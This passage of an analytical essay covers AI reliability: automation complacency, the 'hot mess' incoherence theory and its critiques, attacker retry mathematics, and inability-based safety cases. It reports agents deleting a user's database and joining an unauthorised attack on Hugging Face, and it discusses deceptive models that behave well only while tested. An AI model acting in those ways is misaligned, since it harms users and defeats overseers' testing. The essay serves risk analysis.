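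People will also use the better system far more. If they use the poor one 1,000 times a day and the good one 10,000 times, uncaught errors rise from 10 a day to 90. The good system's users may still be better off, but the people its errors harm may not be its users.

The next table fills in the points between, again with invented figures.

| Reliability | Errors per 1,000 uses | Share caught | Uncaught per 1,000 uses | Uses per day | Uncaught per day |
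|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 95% | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 95% | 50 | 50% | 25 | 4,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 | 10,000 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 1 | None | 1 | 20,000 | 20 |

In this example, harm per use is highest at 95% reliability. Between 90% and 95%, errors halve, but the share that people miss rises two and a half times, from 20% to 50%, so more errors get through. Between 95% and 99%, errors fall to a fifth and the share missed less than doubles, so fewer get through. A more reliable system does more harm per use only when the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. Once people miss every error, any further gain in reliability reduces harm per use, although the daily total can still rise if use grows faster than harm per use falls.

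Whether real checking deteriorates this quickly depends on the task. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. That is 35, 16 and 3 missed tools per 1,000 pictures. As tools became rarer, the volunteers missed a larger share of them, but the number missed kept falling and did not peak at an intermediate frequency.

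Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made worse decisions with the better AI, which is evidence that improving a system can make results worse over some range of quality. The experiment compared only a few levels of quality, so it can't show where further improvement would start to help. It must help eventually, because a recruiter who copied a perfect adviser would make no mistakes. The calculation also assumes that errors are equally easy to spot at every level of reliability. A better system probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain would be harder to catch.

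### Removing the checker, or limiting the use

Full automation removes the bad middle in one sense. When nobody checks the system's output, every error goes uncaught, so each gain in reliability makes the system safer per use. But the harm may be greater at each level of reliability. In the table, removing the people who check the 95% reliable system would double its uncaught errors from 25 to 50 per 1,000 uses. At 99%, removing them would add only one uncaught error per 1,000 uses, from nine to ten, and would save 1,000 checks.

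Full automation therefore makes sense when the system is already good enough to work alone, or when the checking has become a formality. One advantage is that designers can no longer count on a person to cover for a known fault, as Uber counted on its safety driver in Tempe, so they have to build in another safeguard, such as an automatic stop. Rabanser and colleagues similarly hold that agents need to be more consistent when they work alone than when they assist someone. Many agents now operate between 80% and 95% on realistic tasks, and in that range removing the checker would usually be a mistake.

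Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of having a person approve every decision. They expect that reviewers will approve decisions without checking them, or that a less safe product will win the market. They prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, and actions that people can reverse. Such monitoring requires a system that can detect when something has gone wrong, and agents are still poor at identifying their own mistakes.

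Employers can also keep reviewers alert by planting errors for them to find. Airport security services insert fictional weapons into some X-ray images, so that screeners see threats far more often than real passengers carry them. In the table, reviewers catch 80% of errors when a tenth of the results are wrong. If the owner of the 99% reliable system planted 100 errors among every 1,000 real results, a tenth of the results would again be wrong. If reviewers caught 80% of the real errors too, only two would get through per 1,000 uses instead of nine. Reviewers would have a tenth more work, and the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones.

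A firm limit on use does not depend on anyone's attention. Holding the 95% reliable system to 1,000 uses a day would cut its uncaught errors from 100 a day to 25, and barring it from irreversible actions would reduce the harm from each one. Replit's separation of live databases is one such limit. OpenAI set another in the autumn of 2026, when it resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg reports.

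Such limits inconvenience the developer or the user every day, and nobody sees the accidents they prevent. They also look least necessary when a system has done well for months. Owners who relax them because of a good record repeat the inattentive checker's mistake of judging the system by the failures they happen to have seen. It is safer for owners to decide in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the limits and how many uses it would take to collect it.

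## Is an inconsistent system less able to do serious harm?

Inconsistency may limit what an AI system is able to do, in addition to any limits its owners set. The harms people fear most from AI, such as sabotaging a power grid or escaping human control, take many steps that all have to serve the same goal. A system that behaves differently on each attempt may never complete them.

Amodei and colleagues described a version of this idea in 2016, when they discussed machines that learn by trying unfamiliar actions. They wrote that a coherently chosen bad policy may be "more insidious than mere random actions". For example, a robot that steps left or right at random is typically about ten steps from where it started after 100 steps, while a robot that keeps going in one direction is 100 steps away. If there is a staircase 50 steps away in that direction, the second robot will reach it within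 100 steps and the first almost certainly won't.

### The hot-mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) turned this intuition into an argument about superintelligence. The usual fear is that a machine far cleverer than people will pursue a slightly wrong goal so effectively that it overrides everything people care about. He pointed out that this assumes a clever machine will also be coherent, meaning that its behaviour will consistently serve one well-defined goal, and he doubted that it would. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He also observed that when language models did something unexpected, they were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own, and small changes in wording could make them do something else.

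Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If so, he argued, advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents or misinformation than to take over the world.

To test the theory, he recruited 14 researchers he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. One group listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. A second group ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a third ranked them by coherence. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

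Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and it is weak evidence about how the entities behave. His raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed sharply about coherence. He acknowledged that they may have rated clever entities as incoherent because they could not follow those entities' plans. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, readers also objected that organisations become famous by being clever, coherent or both. A list of famous organisations therefore leaves out those that are neither, and can show a trade-off between the two qualities even if none exists in organisations generally. Another objection was that raters may have confused coherence with simplicity. For example, an oak tree is easy to describe, but it doesn't pursue water more coherently than a rat does.

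Even if the trend is real, it doesn't follow that cleverer systems are less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein noted this himself, and gave a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently.

Suppose one system has a capability of 10 and applies half of it coherently, for an effective capability of 5. Another has a capability of 100 and applies only a fifth of it coherently, for an effective capability of 20. The second system is less coherent but four times as effective. A reader of the essay added that developers select for capability multiplied by coherence, because customers have little use for a very capable system that can't stick to a task.

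Another reply compared people with amoebas. People are presumably less coherent by the survey's standard, yet they kill vast numbers of amoebas with bleach, usually without a thought. A powerful agent can do great damage through side effects and carelessness. According to the reply, the argument also requires evidence of how fast coherence falls as power grows, which the survey cannot provide.

Sohl-Dickstein took some comfort from the idea that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, while a coherent system with a wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people. Frequent mistakes would be obvious, but incoherence can also cause a mistake once in a million uses, and developers are unlikely to see that before release.

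### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein helped to replace the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what share of an AI model's errors come from inconsistency. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance:

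error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes are all scatter.

Suppose a model answers a four-option multiple-choice question ten times, choosing A, the right answer, six times and B four times. Each answer counts as 1 for the option it picks and 0 for the others, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. The error is 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, because a wrong answer differs from the right one on both A and the option it picked. The average error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80.

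The model's average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so

bias² = (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32.

The remaining 0.48 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 60%. The same calculation gives these results for other sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A once, B nine times | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
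| A six times, B four times | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| A six times, B twice, C once, D once | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 73% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

A model that spreads its mistakes over B, C and D is more incoherent than an equally accurate one that always picks B when it is wrong. The measure can also be misleading, since the model in the last row is by far the best of the five but has the highest error-incoherence. When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, this version of the measure equals the share of right answers, so a model looks more incoherent as it improves.

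Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula based on the probability the model gave to each option. They got similar results with the squared version.

### What the measurements showed

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, all current at the time. The tasks were difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions meant to reveal dangerous inclinations. In most experiments, the models tried each task at least 30 times. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

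Their most robust finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers compared the model's answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual from those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent.

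A critic on LessWrong, in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, thought this check left another explanation open. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can be made to lead to any of them. The pattern would then reflect how the questions are built, and we would learn little about the models from it. The objection doesn't refute the correlation, but it is a good reason not to assume that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

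Other studies don't settle the matter, partly because they measure different things. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), failed agents that used the most reasoning words contradicted themselves in 1.89% of cases, compared with 0.43% for those that used the fewest. The correlation was 0.04, so the amount of reasoning barely predicted whether a particular agent would contradict itself. By contrast, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that versions of GPT-5.4 had more orderly preferences with reasoning switched on, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the standard version without it.

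Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty level, and on easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues described that trend as noisy.

The team also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily. But these models were trained directly on examples of the right steps, and developers can seldom give an agent in the real world such clear examples.

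The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. In the example above, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and leave the bias² at 0.32. The error would fall by more than half, and most of what remained would come from the model's consistent preference for B. This works for questions because a model can answer the same one many times. An agent usually can't average actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

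### Accidents or plots?

Hägele and colleagues inferred from these results that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Hägele and colleagues cautioned that bias can arise either because a model departs from the objective it was trained on or because that objective departs from what people wanted, and that their tests, which had clear right answers, involved little of the second kind. They worried that where developers choose a poor objective, its flaws would come to dominate the error as models improved and other causes of failure shrank. Pan and colleagues found this kind of error in their traffic simulation, where the larger networks learned to stop on the slip road.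 This behaviour was coherent, but it was wrong because the reward was wrong. Hägele and colleagues concluded that research on reward hacking and badly chosen objectives had become relatively more important.

Critics responded within days. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the researchers had defined incoherence as a share of error, then drawn conclusions about incoherence in the everyday sense. By their definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is extremely coherent. He asked why a model whose variance was a thousand times its bias should make anyone feel safe. He also thought the paper emphasised the wrong results, since in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

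The objection about shares is right. Suppose that in every million uses, a system makes 99 scattered harmful mistakes and one that follows from a consistent wrong aim. Scattered mistakes make up 99% of the total. If developers then eliminate 98 of them, that share falls to 50%, even though the consistent mistake is as frequent as before and the system is much safer. The share shows what a typical failure will look like. To estimate the danger, we also need to know how often each kind of mistake happens and how much damage it does.

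RobertM also argued that the experiments basically assumed away deceptive systems, which would look friendly and merely error-prone while people were measuring them. If a model behaves well on purpose during tests, its wrong aim adds nothing to the measured bias, which limits what any test of this kind can show.

Hägele's team accepted part of the criticism. One member said that a better name would have been something like "consistency of errors across samples," and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The team's revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The team kept its main idea, though, and one researcher argued that a model whose errors came mainly from variance rather than bias would be in a much better position, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from one run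 to the next.

A capable system with a fixed wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction, so widely scattered failures are some evidence that a system has no such goal. A commenter who defended the study on these grounds still thought it offered "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems fair. Varied behaviour can also be a sign of skill, since a good poker player bluffs at random while consistently trying to win. Current systems also make consistent errors. *Value Leakage* (2026) documents that 2026 models' own values bias their answers to estimation questions. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face also had much the same unauthorised aim, even if they went about it differently.

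### One success in ten tries

Error-incoherence describes the results of many attempts at the same task. For some kinds of harm, however, only the most successful attempt matters, as when a burglar fails at nine windows and gets in through the tenth.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time would look unreliable to an employer. Over ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

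1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks, called network ranges. A model succeeded in three of ten attempts in one set of results, and the figure in a later set was six of ten. That difference would matter a great deal to an owner who wanted a dependable worker, but much less to an attacker who could try ten times, because her chance of at least one success would rise only from 97% to almost 100%. Ten attempts are also too few to measure either rate well. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65% for the earlier result and from 26% to 88% for the later one, so chance could account for the whole improvement.

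If somebody can keep trying, an inconsistent agent can be more dangerous than a consistent one with the same average success rate. Consider two agents that each succeed in 30% of their attempts across ten networks. The first is perfectly consistent, so it gets into the same three networks every time and never into the other seven. The second has an independent 30% chance at each network on every attempt, so ten attempts at each will probably get it into nine or all ten. On the Princeton group's scale of run-to-run consistency, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.16.

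Real agents are somewhere in between. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) covers 22 leading models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software tools. In 515 of the 2,376 model-task pairs, or about 22%, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Three attempts will miss some mixed cases, so the true figure is probably higher. In these mixed cases, a failure is little help in predicting whether the model will succeed next time.

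### When failures are noticed

An attacker can't always keep trying, because a failed attempt may give her away. Suppose that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d, and that once they notice one, they stop her for good. Every attempt then ends in one of three ways. It succeeds, with probability p. It fails and the defenders notice, with probability (1 − p)d. Or it fails without anyone noticing, and she is back where she started. Her chance of succeeding before she is caught, S, is therefore

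S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

which gives

S = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d).

For p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.44, or about 68%. The table shows how the answer changes.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Defenders notice 1% of failures | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 36% | 18% | 11% |
| 30% | 98% | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| 60% | 99% | 88% | 75% | 63% |

Unreliability protects well in the upper right of the table, where attempts seldom succeed and defenders usually notice the failures. If defenders notice hardly any failures, an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts still has a 50% chance of getting in. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, noticing 90% of failures doesn't help much, since most attempts succeed.

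Defenders therefore need more than a success rate on a network range. Someone also has to measure how often real defenders would spot the failures, and an alert helps only if people act on it, which OpenAI's staff did not do before the attack on Hugging Face. The formula also optimistically assumes that one alert ends the whole campaign, but an attacker with a list of targets can move on to the next.

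The same arithmetic applies when nobody intends harm. An agent that keeps retrying a failed task can get past a restriction with an unreliable method, because the method has to work only once.

### Where unreliability does protect people

Some plans need many steps in a row to succeed, with no chance to retry a failed one. With a 90% chance of success at each step, a 20-step plan succeeds only about 12% of the time, so an inconsistent system is poorly suited to such plans. Secretly taking control of a country's institutions would probably be like this, because people would be on their guard after the first serious mistake. The hot-mess argument is therefore strongest for the scenario Sohl-Dickstein had in mind.

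The protection shrinks quickly if the system can retry failed steps. If defenders notice only 20% of failures and the system can retry after the rest, the formula above gives it a 98% chance of completing each step and about a 64% chance of completing all 20. If nobody notices any failures, it eventually succeeds almost every time. Computer intruders can often retry, since one who fails at the fifteenth step may still have the access she gained at the fourteenth.

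Long tasks also go wrong in ways that this model leaves out. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. A meltdown would badly hurt a business owner with one agent, but an attacker running fifty could ignore the ones that melted down, as long as they didn't attract attention.

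The review also cites evidence that coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail. A developer who monitors these signs can stop a run before it does damage, but a malicious user can also use them to restart a failing agent sooner, which makes it more effective.

Unreliability does not protect against harm that takes a single wrong step. The Replit agent did not need a long plan to delete Jason Lemkin's database, and consistency would not have made the deletion worse. Harms like this come from the system's mistakes, so a more reliable system is less likely to cause them.

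### Inability as a reason for calm

Developers now make a more careful version of the argument that Brooks and Etzioni made a decade earlier. They make it in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not cause a certain kind of harm even if it or its user tried. The developer doesn't need to know the model's goals to make this argument, which covers both deliberate misuse and misbehaviour by the model. Unlike most of the claims made in 2016, it also rests on tests of the model in question.

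The tests can still be too weak to support the conclusion. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk from automated AI research was very low. That judgement depends heavily on what the models can't yet do, because the concern is that AI systems might take over much of the research. The evidence included a survey about the use of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which also drew on some of Anthropic's non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and other problems. METR criticised the evidence but did not conclude that the risk was high.

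Inconsistency makes it harder to show that a model is unable to do a dangerous task. Suppose a model fails such a task ten times out of ten. By the reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, someone who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row, and a task that takes an agent many hours is expensive to run 300 times.

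The rate also depends on the software around the model, which other people can change after the developer has finished testing. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) left the models unaltered but gave agents targeted instructions, and blocked certain actions, at the points where earlier runs had gone wrong. On a set of 87 tasks, the share that GPT-5.6 Sol solved in both of two attempts rose from 64.4% to 73.6%, while the share it solved at least once rose by only 1.2 percentage points. The model could already do most of these tasks, and the changes mainly made it do them more dependably. Agarwal and Jain work for a company, Failproof AI, that may have an interest in the result, and the tasks were ordinary ones. But if the same technique works on dangerous tasks, a model's unreliability depends partly on how its developer happened to run it.

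An inability argument is the kind of safeguard Taylor and colleagues warned about in 2016, because developers are working to make it false. It can be sound for one model and fail for its successor a few months later. It can also fail without much warning, because a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts may be only slightly more skilled than one that succeeds in none. By the time a test shows a few successes, an attacker willing to keep trying already has most of what she needs. A developer who relies on inability therefore has to build the next safeguard, such as monitoring that catches failed attempts, while the model is still failing the tests.
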